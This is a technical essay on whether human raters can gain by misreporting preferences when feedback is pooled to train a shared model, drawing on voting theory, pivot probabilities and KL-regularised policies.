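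A rule can be strategyproof in the large even when every rater is pivotal in every pool. Suppose the developer chooses a if the number of type 1 reports is even, and b if it is odd. In a pool of any size, a rater who switches between the two reports changes the model for everyone. But a rater who doesn't know the exact count can't tell which report leads to which policy. If there are 100 raters, and one of them believes that each of the others independently has a 10% chance of reporting type 1, switching changes the probability of b by less than one in a billion. The expected gain from lying therefore vanishes as the pool grows.

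*Threshold Strategy-Proofness* gives a standard that rules this out by requiring that no voter can gain more than a limited amount once the electorate is large enough. For anonymous voting rules and utilities that change gradually from one alternative to another, this requirement is equivalent to any single voter's influence shrinking to zero as the electorate grows.

### Truth as one of many best reports

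As the number of raters grows to infinity, a rater who shares a model with all the others gets the same policy whatever they report. Telling the truth is then optimal only because every report is equally good for the rater. Hellwig writes that people in this position "may as well communicate their true preferences", which is a much weaker reason for honesty than a strategyproof rule usually offers. It doesn't settle whether indifferent raters actually tell the truth.

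A developer could try to make honest reporting strictly better than lying. In *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, Núñez and Pivato propose a random check, which they compare to a tax audit. With a small probability q, the organiser sets aside the usual result, picks one voter and two alternatives at random, and implements the alternative that voter ranked higher. A voter who reverses any pair of alternatives risks getting the worse one, so honesty is strictly best whenever the check takes place.

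The check works only if its threat outweighs the possible gain from swinging an ordinary vote. Each of k voters has only a q/k chance of being picked, so Núñez and Pivato assume that voters believe the probability of a near-tie falls faster than 1/k. The organiser can then let q shrink to zero as the electorate grows, so that the usual result almost always stands. The 1/√k rate of Theorem 1 would be too slow. If 10,000 voters each choose independently between two alternatives with equal probability, the chance of a tie is about 0.8%, while each voter's chance of being picked is only 0.01% even if the organiser always runs the check.

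This version of the check would also miss the lie in the running example. A type 1 rater who reports (1, −1) exaggerates how much better b is than a, but still ranks b first, so under the check the rater gets b whether or not they lie. Núñez and Pivato separately treat voting rules that count intensity.

### Different models for different raters

Strategyproofness in the large becomes demanding again when a rater's report decides which model that rater gets. In 2013 Wharton, a business school, adopted a system for allocating MBA courses in which students in effect buy courses at market-clearing prices. In training slides quoted by Azevedo and Budish, Wharton told students that each is "only one of 1600" and so can't influence the prices, and that they should therefore state their true preferences so that the system can buy them the best schedule they can afford. A rater of a shared model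 has just as little influence on the model, but the rater's report doesn't choose anything for that rater alone, so Wharton's advice gives the rater no reason to be honest.

The evidence on misreporting that Azevedo and Budish cite also comes from settings with individual allocations. For example, studies of uniform-price auctions found negligible misreporting with as few as 13 bidders. Those bidders had something of their own to lose by lying, so the finding doesn't carry over to raters who share a model.

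To see what the standard rules out, suppose a developer has already trained two models, with policies a and b from the running example, and uses each rater's report only to decide which model that rater gets. The simplest rule gives each rater the model with the higher reward in their report. This rule is envy-free, since anyone who prefers the other model could have had it. It is also exactly strategyproof for any number of raters, because lying never gets a rater a model they like more.

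Another natural rule gives each rater the model trained for the weights nearest to the ones they report. Suppose the developer trained model a for people with weights (1/2, 1/2) and model b for people with weights (1, 0).

| Rater's true weights | Utility from a | Utility from b | Model by highest reward | Model by nearest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.75 | b | b |
| (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0 | a | a |
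| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.45 | b | a |
| (0.4, 0) | 0.20 | 0.30 | b | a |

The rater with weights (0.4, 0) cares only about detail, like type 1, but chooses less consistently between outputs and so has smaller weights. These weights are slightly closer to (1/2, 1/2) than to (1, 0), so the rater gets a, the less detailed model. By answering as if the weights were (1, 0), the rater gets b and gains 0.10. Other raters' reports don't affect this gain, so it is the same with ten raters as with ten million, and the rule is not strategyproof in the large.

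Comparing only the directions of the weight vectors would give this rater b, but it would not make the rule strategyproof. A rater with weights (1, 0.45) gets 0.725 from a and 0.75 from b, but would be assigned a because their weights are closer in direction to a's weights, (1/2, 1/2). Whether nearest-weight matching is strategyproof depends on the weights the developer attaches to each model. If a's weights were (0.6, 0.8), matching by ordinary distance would give every rater the model they prefer, so the rule would be strategyproof.

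Azevedo and Budish's second theorem suggests a repair for rules like this. If a rule gives people reason to lie but has equilibria that change smoothly with the distribution of preferences, the designer can ask for true preferences, estimate the distribution from the reports, and submit each person's equilibrium lie for them. The resulting rule is strategyproof in the large and, in the limit, produces the same outcomes as the original equilibrium. Here the best lie is to report the weights attached to whichever model one prefers, so a developer who submitted that lie for every rater would be assigning models by highest reported reward.

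Misreporting can also benefit participants when places are scarce. Azevedo and Budish describe a course auction in which students divide a budget of points among courses and the highest bids win. A student who values three courses equally would honestly bid a third of the budget on each. If every course takes two thirds of the budget to win, the student gets nothing, but could have won one course by bidding everything on it. A developer who let raters bid for places on several models of limited capacity would face the same problem however many raters took part.

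Developers might instead train one model per group of raters, such as one per country. If raters can't misstate their group, each group is a separate shared-model pool, and any anonymous rule within it is strategyproof in the large as long as the group grows. The guarantee for a small country therefore depends on the number of raters in that country, not in the whole pool. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Usunier (2022), in *Implementing Fairness Constraints in Markets Using Taxes and Subsidies*, find something similar in a model of advertising markets, where fairness constraints on a group of buyers preserve the large-market incentives if that group grows with the market. If raters state their own country, however, it becomes part of the report, and anyone who prefers another country's model can gain by claiming to live there.

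## How fast does one rater's influence shrink as the pool grows?

How many raters a developer needs depends on how quickly one rater's influence falls as the pool grows, which strategyproofness in the large doesn't specify. Under welfare-maximising pooling with k raters, the effect of one report on the average reward always shrinks in proportion to 1/k. One report usually has no effect on the chosen policy, but occasionally it determines which policy is chosen. How often that happens depends on how the other raters' preferences are spread.

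### A small shift and a sudden jump

If rater i reports θ′ᵢ instead of θᵢ, the mean weights change by (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ)/k, so the score of a policy π changes by

(1/k) · (θ′ᵢ − θᵢ) · φ(π)

Reported weights lie between −1 and 1, so a rater can change each of their weights by at most 2. In a pool of k raters, this can change the score of policy a, which has features (1/2, 1/2), by at most 2/k. With 10,000 raters, the maximum change is 0.0002.

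But the developer picks the policy with the highest score, so the effect of a lie depends on the lead of one policy over another. When a type 1 rater reports (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), the score of a falls by 1/(2k) and the score of b stays the same. The lie can change the choice from a to b only if a's lead under honest reports is no more than 1/(2k).

With equal numbers of each type, a leads by 1/8 at every pool size.

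| Raters | a's lead if all are honest | a's lead after one lie | Choice after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | −0.125 | b |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0 | tie |
| 6 | 0.125 | 0.042 | a |
| 40 | 0.125 | 0.1125 | a |

No other report within the cap helps b more against a, so with six or more raters, a lone type 1 rater can't change the outcome by lying, though several lying together still might. In general, if a leads b by Δ, a lone type 1 rater can't put b ahead in a pool of more than 1/(2Δ) raters.

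The lead may be tiny. In the earlier near-tie between 2,001 type 1 raters and 1,001 type 2 raters, policy a leads by about 0.00008 per rater, and one lie shifts the lead by about 0.00017, so the choice switches to b. This barely lowers average welfare. The 2,001 type 1 raters each gain 1/4 and the 1,001 type 2 raters each lose 1/2, so total welfare falls by only 1/4. A single lie can only replace the best policy with one that is almost as good on average, because such a small shift could not close a larger gap.

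The jump comes from taking the maximum, and a policy that varied smoothly with the scores would barely move. Averaging keeps the shift small, so rules that don't average may allow larger ones. MaxMin-RLHF scores each policy by how its worst-off rater fares, and a single report can set that minimum in a pool of any size. Suppose there are any number of type 1 raters and at least one type 2 rater, whose weights are (1/2, 1/2) as in the earlier MaxMin example. If everyone is honest, the worst-off rater gets 1/2 under a and 3/8 under b. If one type 1 rater reports (1, −1), that rater appears to get 0 from a, and b wins, however many others are honest. MaxMin-RLHF can still be strategyproof in the large because, under a full-support belief, someone else in a large pool will almost certainly have already submitted the most extreme report.

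With two policies, the expected gain from a lie is the chance that it changes the outcome multiplied by the stake, which is how much the liar gains from the change. Under welfare-maximising pooling between a and b, the stake for type 1 is 1/4 if the lie replaces a with b, and 1/8 if it creates or breaks a tie that the developer would settle with a coin toss. These stakes don't depend on the size of the pool, whereas in the earlier example of averaged answer lengths, the stake shrinks as the pool grows.

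### Three rates

Suppose a type 1 rater believes that the others will be honest and that each is independently type 1 with probability p, called the lean. Each type 2 report adds 1/2 to a's total lead over b, each honest type 1 report subtracts 1/4, and the lie subtracts a further 1/2. The lie therefore matters only if a's total lead would otherwise be 0, 1/4 or 1/2. Switching one of the other raters from type 2 to type 1 changes the lead by 3/4, so for any pool size the lie matters at exactly one value of x, the number of type 1 raters among the others. That value is 25 out of 39 in a pool of 40, 265 out of 399 in a pool of 400, and 6,665 out of 9,999 in a pool of 10,000. In these three pools, the lie turns a narrow win for a into a tie.

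If X is the number of type 1 raters among the other k − 1, then

P(X = x) = C(k − 1, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)^(k − 1 − x)

where C(k − 1, x) is the number of ways to choose x of the k − 1 raters. The exact chances of being pivotal are below, rounded to two or three figures. In the last column, the rater has no idea what the lean is and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

| Raters | Lean known to be 1/2 | Lean known to be 2/3 | Lean unknown |
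|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 400 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.042 | 0.0025 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁴⁸ | 0.0085 | 0.0001 |

Multiplying by the stake of 1/8 gives the expected gain. For a lean of 2/3, it is about 0.016 with 40 raters, 0.005 with 400 and 0.001 with 10,000. With 41 raters, the lie would make b win outright at the one count where it matters, so the expected gain would be about twice as large as with 40.

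Stirling's approximation for factorials explains the two columns in which the lean is known. Writing t for x/(k − 1), which is close to 2/3, it gives

P(X = x) ≈ e^(−(k − 1)D) / √(2π(k − 1)t(1 − t))

D = t · ln(t/p) + (1 − t) · ln((1 − t)/(1 − p))

D measures how far the lean is from the share of type 1 raters at which the lie would matter. If the lean is 2/3, D is practically zero and the chance that the lie matters is about 0.85/√k, because the number of type 1 raters varies randomly over about √k likely values and the lie matters at only one of them. If the lean is 1/2, D is about 0.057, and every extra 100 raters cut the chance by a factor of almost 300.

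When the lean is unknown, we can calculate the probabilities exactly. Suppose we draw k random numbers between 0 and 1. One is the lean, and each of the other raters gets one of the rest. A rater is type 1 if their number is below the lean. The lean is equally likely to be the smallest number, the second smallest, and so on up to the largest, so the number of type 1 raters takes each whole-number value from 0 to k − 1 with probability 1/k.

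The 1/k rate can also hold for a rater who is less uncertain about the lean. In a large pool, the lie can matter only if the lean is within roughly 1/√k of 2/3. The probability of that is of order 1/√k, and the chance of then hitting the exact count is also of order 1/√k, so the chance that the lie matters is of order 1/k. More precisely, it is close to g/k, where g is the rater's probability density for the lean at 2/3. A rater who thinks the lean is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.7 has a density of 10 there, and so has about one chance in 1,000 of being pivotal among 10,000 raters. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, which excludes 2/3, the chance would again be exponentially small.

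A rater's own type is also evidence about the lean. A type 1 rater who started with no idea of the lean should think high leans more likely. This update raises the chance of being pivotal by about a third in large pools, and from 0.025 to 0.032 in a pool of 40.

### What raters can plausibly know

Election researchers have long disagreed about which of these calculations to use. Fischer (1999), in *The Probability of Being Decisive*, objects that the usual method assumes voters know in advance how many people will vote for each candidate. According to Fischer, I. J. Good and Lawrence Mayer gave the correct formula in 1975, but others then ignored and forgot it.

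Leung and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Chamberlain and Rothschild's *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote* (1981). In a majority election between A and B, one voter knows that each of the others will choose A with probability 0.51. Another thinks the probability could be anything from 0.49 to 0.53. As the number of voters grows, the chance of casting the deciding vote falls exponentially for the first voter but only at the 1/k rate for the second.

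The exponential fall may begin only when the pool is large. With 10,000 other voters, the chance of an exact tie is about 0.11% for the voter who knows the lean and 0.24% for the one who doesn't. A one-point lead is no larger than the random variation in a sample of that size, so chance can still produce a tie. With a million others, the chances are about 10⁻⁹⁰ and 0.0025%. Roughly, the exponential rate takes over only when k is well above 1/g², where g is the distance between the lean and the tie point. A developer who relies on one side's lead to make individual lies pointless therefore needs either a clear lead or a very large pool.

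Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, argue more generally that the chance of deciding an election always depends on a statistical model of how people vote. Calculations of voting power have usually assumed that everyone votes by tossing a coin. For a majority vote, that assumption puts the expected result exactly at a tie and produces the 1/√k rate. Real elections look more like the case with an uncertain lean. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* found that the frequency of one-vote margins was inversely related to election size over a wide range of sizes, except in the smallest US elections.

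A rater's chance of being pivotal can't fall much below 1/k unless the result is almost certain in advance. Toby Ord proves this in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), assuming only that the probability distribution of the vote share has a single peak. In the running example, b needs a type 1 share above 2/3 to win. Suppose a rater gives this a 10% chance. The average density between 2/3 and 1 is then 0.1 divided by 1/3, or 0.3. If the peak is below 2/3, the density falls throughout this range, so it is at least 0.3 at 2/3. If the peak is above 2/3, the density rises between shares of 0 and 2/3, so at 2/3 it is at least the average over that range, which is 0.9 divided by 2/3, or 1.35. Either way, the density at 2/3 is at least 0.3, so the chance of being pivotal is at least about 0.3/k.

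The 1/k rate seems the most sensible default for contractors who see only their own comparisons. That could change if the developer publishes results between rounds of rating. *Three Stories about the Chance of Casting a Pivotal Vote* (Usher, 2011) describes a "common sense" model in which people infer the chance of a tie from past election results. Raters who learned that one option had barely won the last round would expect another near-tie, and would have more reason to lie than raters who were told nothing.

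Counting raters can also overstate how much protection a pool gives. A rater with weights (1, 1/2) gets 3/4 from either policy and, when honest, adds nothing to either side's lead. If 9,600 of 10,000 raters are like this and the other 400 are of types 1 and 2, a type 1 rater who knows this and expects a lean of 2/3 among the 400 has a 4.2% chance of being pivotal. That is the same chance as in a pool of 400.

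### A ceiling on average influence

These rates are for one pooling rule, and another rule might give raters more influence. Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky (2000), in *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence*, bound that influence when participants' types are independent. They measure a participant's influence by how much that person's action can change the probability of the outcome. They prove that simple majority rule with identically distributed types gives the greatest average influence, and that the number of people whose influence exceeds any fixed threshold is bounded regardless of how many participate.

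A simple version of the argument uses variance. Suppose each rater is equally likely to be type 1 or type 2, all reports are independent, and the rule chooses between a and b. Let Vᵢ be the difference that rater i's report makes to the probability of b, averaged over what the others might report. Learning rater i's report moves the probability of b up or down by Vᵢ/2, and so accounts for Vᵢ²/4 of the variance in the outcome. Because the reports are independent, these separate contributions can't add up to more than the total variance, which is at most 1/4 for an outcome with two possibilities. Hence

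V₁² + … + Vₖ² ≤ 1

The average influence is therefore at most 1/√k, and at most 1/α² raters can have influence of α or more. So no more than 100 raters can each change the probability of b by at least 10 percentage points, however large the pool is. Majority voting comes close to the bound on the average, with an average influence of about 0.80/√k.

Becker (2011), in *On the Number of alpha-Pivotal Players*, derives similar bounds by splitting variance in the same way. Becker's bound is looser than Al-Najjar and Smorodinsky's, but it requires only pairwise independent types, so it allows some dependence among larger groups.

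The ceiling limits average influence, so a rule can still give a few raters a lot of influence. Under a rule that always follows rater 1, V₁ is 1 and everyone else's influence is 0, which satisfies the inequality with equality. The ceiling also limits only the effect that a rater can predict. Under the earlier odd-or-even rule, every rater is always pivotal, yet everyone's influence is 0 if the types are equally likely. If raters are unsure of the lean, they no longer treat the others' types as independent, so the inequality applies separately at each possible value of the lean.

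### How voting rules compare

In *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, Carroll (2012) measures the incentive to lie by a rule's susceptibility, which is the most expected utility that anyone could gain by misreporting. For voting rules, utilities run from 0 to 1, and the voter may hold any belief in which the other votes are independent draws from a single distribution. Unlike strategyproofness in the large, susceptibility gives a number for each size of electorate, and that number bounds the gain under every such belief.

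*A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* (Carroll, 2013) calculates these numbers for several well-known rules. The table shows the results for five candidates and N other voters when N is large.

| Rule | Susceptibility | With 10,000 other voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | between 0.80/√N and 1.26/√N | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| Borda count | at least 1.60/√N | at least 1.6% |
| Single transferable vote | at least 2.26/√N | at least 2.3% |

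The Borda count gives a candidate more points for each place higher in a voter's ranking. In Carroll's example, a voter who believes the others are evenly split between two front-runners moves the less preferred one from second place to last. This changes the gap between the two by several points, so it can change the winner at several different tallies. Like the type 1 rater who pretends to dislike warmth, the voter exaggerates how bad the rival option is. With more candidates, the voter can push the rival further down, and the lower bound on susceptibility grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

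The single transferable vote eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices in each round and transfers those votes to the voters' next choices. In Carroll's construction for five candidates, the two weakest candidates each get about a sixteenth of the first choices on average, and which of them survives the first round determines the winner. Only an eighth of the electorate decides that contest, so an exact tie is much more likely than it would be if the two candidates shared all the votes. Each additional candidate halves the first-choice share of these two, so the lower bound on susceptibility grows by a factor of √2. Carroll notes that several rules others had described as resistant to manipulation are more susceptible than plurality.

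Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head result is least bad, and the lower bound on a manipulator's gain under it falls only in proportion to N^(−1/4). To get this rate, Carroll lets the manipulator's belief change with the size of the electorate, so that the decisive tie always occurs within a group of about 2√N voters. Azevedo and Budish's theorem implies that the gain falls at about 1/√N or faster under any one fixed full-support belief. The proven constant in Carroll's bound is only about 0.0002, so minimax may look less manipulable than plurality in any electorate of realistic size, even though its guaranteed rate is worse.

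A better voting rule can lower the constant. Carroll constructs a rule for three candidates that gradually transfers votes from candidates with little support to those voters' second choices, so voters have less reason to abandon a favourite who has little chance of winning. Its susceptibility is at most about 0.49/√N in large electorates, compared with 0.80/√N for plurality. A developer using this rule would need fewer than half as many raters as with plurality to achieve the same limit on the gain from lying.

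### How common manipulable profiles are

Carroll looks for the belief that makes lying most attractive. The earlier lower bound from *The Geometry of Manipulation* instead applies to the share of profiles that can be manipulated when every ranking is equally likely. It is a quantitative version of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem for rules that treat all candidates alike. A later theorem drops this restriction on the rule and covers three or more candidates. Unless a rule is close to one that nobody can manipulate, the manipulable share still falls no faster than a fixed inverse power of the number of voters and candidates.

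These theorems imply that when all rankings are equally likely, no rule with three or more possible winners can make profitable lies exponentially rare for every voter, unless the rule comes ever closer to being unmanipulable, as a dictatorship is. If some voter can gain by lying in a share s of all profiles, then at least one of the k voters can gain in a share of s/k or more. When s is inverse-polynomial, s/k is too.

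The guaranteed rates of manipulation are far too small to matter to a developer. For four candidates, 10,000 voters and a rule that would have to change on half of all profiles to become a dictatorship, *The Geometry of Manipulation* guarantees only that at least about 2 in 10³⁵ profiles can be manipulated. Under plurality, roughly one profile in a hundred is a near-tie at that size. The theorems also bound how often voters can gain by lying, but not how much they gain. They apply only to rules that use rankings and, like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, don't cover a choice between two policies.

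## Can truth be nearly optimal against every possible pool?

Under welfare-maximising pooling, a rater who learns that two policies are nearly tied can gain 1/4 by lying, however many other raters there are. In a large pool, a rater who doesn't know how the others have reported is unlikely to be pivotal. A developer can remove the opportunity to exploit a near-tie by leaving part of the decision to chance, but will then sometimes use a policy with lower welfare.

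### Turning a jump into a slope

Under any deterministic rule that can choose more than one policy, there is some set of reports for which a single rater is pivotal. If two complete sets of reports lead to different policies, changing one rater's report at a time will turn the first set into the second. The policy must change at some step, and the rater whose report changes at that step decides the outcome, given everyone else's reports. This holds however large the pool is.

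A randomised rule can spread the change over many steps. Suppose 100 raters vote for a or b, and the developer chooses b with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Each vote moves the probability by one percentage point, but a policy with 60 votes loses 40% of the time. A steeper rule could always choose a if b has 45 votes or fewer, always choose b if it has 55 or more, and raise the probability of b by ten percentage points per vote in between. This rule makes fewer mistakes, but a vote near a tie moves the probability ten times as much.

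The slope cannot be arbitrarily shallow. If a has probability 1 under one set of reports and b has probability 1 under another, at most k changes of report separate the two sets, and together those changes lower the probability of a from 1 to 0. At least one change must therefore lower it by 1/k or more.

### From influence to incentives

Birrell and Pass prove that a limit on influence is also a limit on the gain from lying. Hold the other raters' reports fixed, and let P(j) be the probability that the rule chooses policy j when rater i is honest, and Q(j) the probability when rater i lies. The distance between the two distributions is

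D = ½ · Σ |P(j) − Q(j)|

where the sum runs over all policies. A rule has maximum influence ξ if D never exceeds ξ, for any rater, any two reports by that rater and any reports from the others. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, such a rule is ε-incentive-compatible with ε = ξ.

To prove this, write the liar's gain as

Σ [Q(j) − P(j)] · u(j)

where u(j) is the rater's true utility from policy j. The policies that the lie makes less likely contribute zero or less, so dropping them can't lower the sum. For the rest, u(j) is at most 1, so the gain is at most the total probability that the lie adds to these policies. Both distributions sum to 1, so the probability added to some policies equals the probability taken from others, and each is half of Σ |P(j) − Q(j)|, which is D. The gain is therefore at most D, and so at most ξ. Birrell and Pass state the bound as 2ξ, but their argument gives ξ.

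The proof doesn't depend on what the rater believes, and it holds for every set of reports from the others. The converse is false, because in a majority vote between two policies, one voter can have an influence of 1 even though nobody can gain by lying.

### The 1/k threshold

Birrell and Pass use the lemma to randomize any deterministic voting rule. For each outcome, they count how many ballots would have to change for it to win under the original rule. The original winner has a count of 0. They give each outcome a weight of 1 − s × count, or zero if that is negative, and draw an outcome with probability proportional to its weight. Changing one ballot changes each count by at most 1, and so each weight by at most s. With M possible outcomes, setting s = ε/(M(M + 1 + ε)) makes the randomized rule ε-incentive-compatible.

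Birrell and Pass give the example of an election with 100 million voters, three outcomes and ε = 0.001. An outcome then has no chance if more than about 12,000 ballots would have to change for it to win. They round this up to 12,500 and describe it as a winning margin. Under plurality, however, changing one ballot can move a vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the margin by two. The leader is therefore certain to win only with a margin of about 24,000 votes, which is still only 0.024% of the electorate.

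The cutoff depends on ε and the number of outcomes but not on the number of voters, so under the same guarantee, a leader in a small pool needs a much larger percentage margin to be certain of winning. With 10,000 raters and ε = 0.001, the cutoff of 12,000 ballots is larger than the pool, so even a policy that every rater ranked first would win only about 46% of the time. With ε = 0.01, the cutoff falls to about 1,200 ballots, and a leader needs a margin of 24 percentage points to be certain of winning.

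In general the cutoff is roughly M²/ε ballots, which is a small share of the pool only if ε is much larger than 1/k. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/k, say as 1/√k, that share falls to zero as the pool grows, so every deterministic voting rule has a close approximation that is ε-incentive-compatible. If ε is below 1/(kM³), only trivial rules remain, the lotteries in Gibbard's theorem. For three outcomes and 10,000 raters, that threshold is about four in a million.

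The proof of the second half takes a rule that limits the gain from lying to ε and adds a penalty for lying. Birrell and Pass mix this rule with a second one that picks a random voter and tends to choose outcomes that this voter ranks highly, so a lie risks a loss whenever the second rule applies. If ε is below 1/(kM³), they can apply the second rule often enough for that loss to cancel any gain. The mixture is then exactly strategyproof, so it is trivial by Gibbard's theorem, and so is the original rule, because it is part of the mixture.

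Trivial rules are a poor substitute for voting. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) notes that if a strategyproof rule must also treat voters equally and respect unanimous first choices, Gibbard's result leaves only random dictatorship. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) reports that, in the worst case, the best available total utility is of order M^1.5 times what random dictatorship delivers, compared with √M times for the best randomised rule.

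Above the threshold, errors near ties are unavoidable. Birrell and Pass show that with three outcomes and ε = 0.05, no ε-incentive-compatible rule can choose the original rule's winner with a probability of 0.7 or more at every set of reports, unless the original rule is a dictatorship. Near a tie, one ballot can change the original rule's winner but can barely change the probabilities, so an ε-incentive-compatible rule can't reliably choose the winner on both sides of the tie. When their construction errs, it chooses an outcome that nearly won, which does the least harm by the original rule's own standard.

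A weaker definition of strategyproofness can avoid this threshold. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) uses a condition that rules out only lies that would help a voter under every set of utilities consistent with the voter's ranking. Rules that meet this condition can come arbitrarily close to any deterministic rule. But a rater knows their own utilities and may still gain a lot by lying under such a rule.

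### A policy tied to a reference model

Many developers already use a softened rule of this kind for other reasons. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. For a given prompt, the developer chooses the probabilities π(y) of the possible outputs y to maximise

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

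where r is the pooled reward and π₀ gives the reference model's probabilities. The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero if the policy matches the reference and grows as the two diverge. The coefficient β sets the price of divergence.

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one output to another must leave the total unchanged. So r(y) − β · ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] must have the same value for every output, which gives

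π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation. Outputs with higher rewards become more likely, but every output that the reference model might produce keeps a nonzero probability. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that this formula generalises a standard tool of differential privacy, a related way to bound one person's influence on an output. Birrell and Pass use the same tool in a second version of their construction.

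In the running example, let a and b be the only two outputs, with equal probability under the reference model. If a leads b by L in the pooled reward, the policy produces b with probability

P(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(L/β))

When a type 1 rater reports (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), the lead falls by 1/(2k). The curve is steepest at L = 0, where its slope is 1/(4β), so the lie raises the probability of b by at most 1/(4β) × 1/(2k) = 1/(8βk). Type 1 prefers b to a by 1/4, so

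gain from lying ≤ 1/(32βk)

whatever the other raters report.

The same bound holds for a type 2 rater, who can shift the lead only half as far but cares twice as much about the outcome. Among all raters whose weights lie between −1 and 1, the largest bound is 9/(256βk), about an eighth higher, which applies, for example, to a rater with weights (1/2, −1/2). The regularised policy is therefore asymptotically strategyproof in this example for any fixed β, while welfare-maximising pooling without regularisation is not.

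The argument extends to any reference model and any number of outputs. Let R be the range of the rater's true utility across outputs, and let S be the range of the lie's changes to the outputs' scores. If the scores move gradually from their honest to their false values, the rater's expected utility changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the utilities and the score changes, divided by β. A covariance can't exceed a quarter of the product of the two ranges, so the gain from lying is at most RS/(4β). If every reported reward lies between 0 and 1, then R is at most 1 and S is at most 2/k, so the gain is at most 1/(2βk). A result in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) implies that if a lie changes no score by more than s, it changes no output's probability by more than s/(2β), however many outputs there are.

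### What the protection costs

The regularised policy sometimes produces b even when a is better on average. If everyone is honest and a's average welfare is higher than b's by L, the expected loss of average welfare is L × P(b). This loss is largest, at about 0.28β, when L is about 1.28β. With equal numbers of both types, L is 1/8.

| β | Raters | Most a lone type 1 rater can gain | Welfare loss with equal numbers of each type | Largest welfare loss for any lead |
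|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.0078 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.00003 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.078 | 0.0000005 | 0.0028 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0000005 | 0.0028 |

With β = 0.1 and equal numbers of each type, the model produces b 22% of the time and loses about 6% of the best attainable welfare. Cutting β to 0.01 almost eliminates this loss but multiplies the bound on the gain by ten. The product of the bound and the largest welfare loss is about 0.009/k for any β, so only more raters can reduce both. A developer can use a larger pool to reduce both by shrinking β as the pool grows. If β = 1/√k, both fall in proportion to 1/√k. If β shrinks as fast as 1/k, the bound on the gain stops falling, which is consistent with Birrell and Pass's threshold.

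Regularisation also creates incentives to lie where there were none. In a pool of 40 with equal numbers of each type, a lone type 1 rater can't change the outcome of welfare-maximising pooling, so the rater gains nothing from the lie. Under the regularised policy with β = 0.1, the same lie raises the probability of b from 22.3% to 24.5%, and the rater gains 0.0056. Under this policy, a type 1 rater gains a little from the lie whatever the others report.

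Regularisation hardly changes the average expected gain from lying for a rater who knows nothing about the lean. Without it, the expected gain from type 1's lie averages 1/(6k) over neighbouring pool sizes, and with β = 0.01 the gain is still about 1/(6k). Regularisation replaces a rare large gain with a small one that is always available, so it protects against raters who know a lot about the others but does little about those who know nothing.

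### Does the guarantee hold in practice?

Developers sometimes use very small values of β. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used a coefficient of 0.001 when training language models on school mathematics problems. If a developer pooled preferences with that coefficient and rewards between 0 and 1, the general bound of 1/(2βk) would be 0.05 for 10,000 raters. For 500 or fewer, it would be at least 1 and therefore uninformative. In experiments that trained models from scratch, the same paper used 0.04, but penalised divergence from a recent snapshot of the model being trained. A reference that moves with the model doesn't hold the final policy near any fixed distribution, so the formula above doesn't describe the result.

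Some developers may drop the penalty. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing it changed average accuracy on reasoning tests by less than one percentage point, with increases for two training methods and a decrease for a third. Those tasks have checkable answers. Preference learning may need the penalty more, because a policy that strays far from the reference can exploit errors in the reward model. Still, a developer who sets β for performance has no particular reason to choose a value that protects against lying. A developer can also undo the protection after training by having the model always give its most probable answer, which brings back the jump at a tie.

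The derivation assumes that training finds the best policy exactly. Zhang and colleagues consider a policy whose probabilities are all within a factor of e^h of the ideal ones and find that their guarantee weakens by 2h. More raters would not reduce that error.

The derivation also averages the raters' weights directly, whereas developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's labels. In Zhang and colleagues' bound for that case, the influence of one label is inversely proportional to the amount of data in the direction the comparisons cover least. If only 50 of a million comparisons involve outputs that differ in warmth, those 50 labels determine the weight on warmth, and a rater who supplied ten of them has a lot of influence over it, even in a pool of 10,000 raters.

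### Making lies costly

Under a regularised policy, a rater can gain only a little by lying, but an honest report is still not the best one. Núñez and Pivato's random check can make it strictly the best. With probability q, the check lets one rater's ranking of two policies decide the outcome.

Suppose there are M policies and the rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let γ be the smallest difference in utility between any two policies that the rater doesn't value equally, and let τ be the probability, in the rater's view, that a single report could change the pooled result. The check draws this rater with probability 1/k and any particular pair with probability 2/(M(M − 1)). A lie that reverses at least one pair therefore costs at least 2qγ/(kM(M − 1)). It can gain at most 1, and only if the check doesn't run and the result is nearly tied, so the expected gain is at most (1 − q)τ. Honesty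 is strictly best if

2qγ/(kM(M − 1)) > (1 − q)τ

Núñez and Pivato call a set of beliefs regular if kτ tends to zero as the pool grows, meaning that the chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/k. The organiser can then set q to √(kτ). Both q and kτ/q then tend to zero. Because q tends to zero, the pooled result almost always stands. Because kτ/q tends to zero, the inequality holds for any γ above zero once the pool is large enough.

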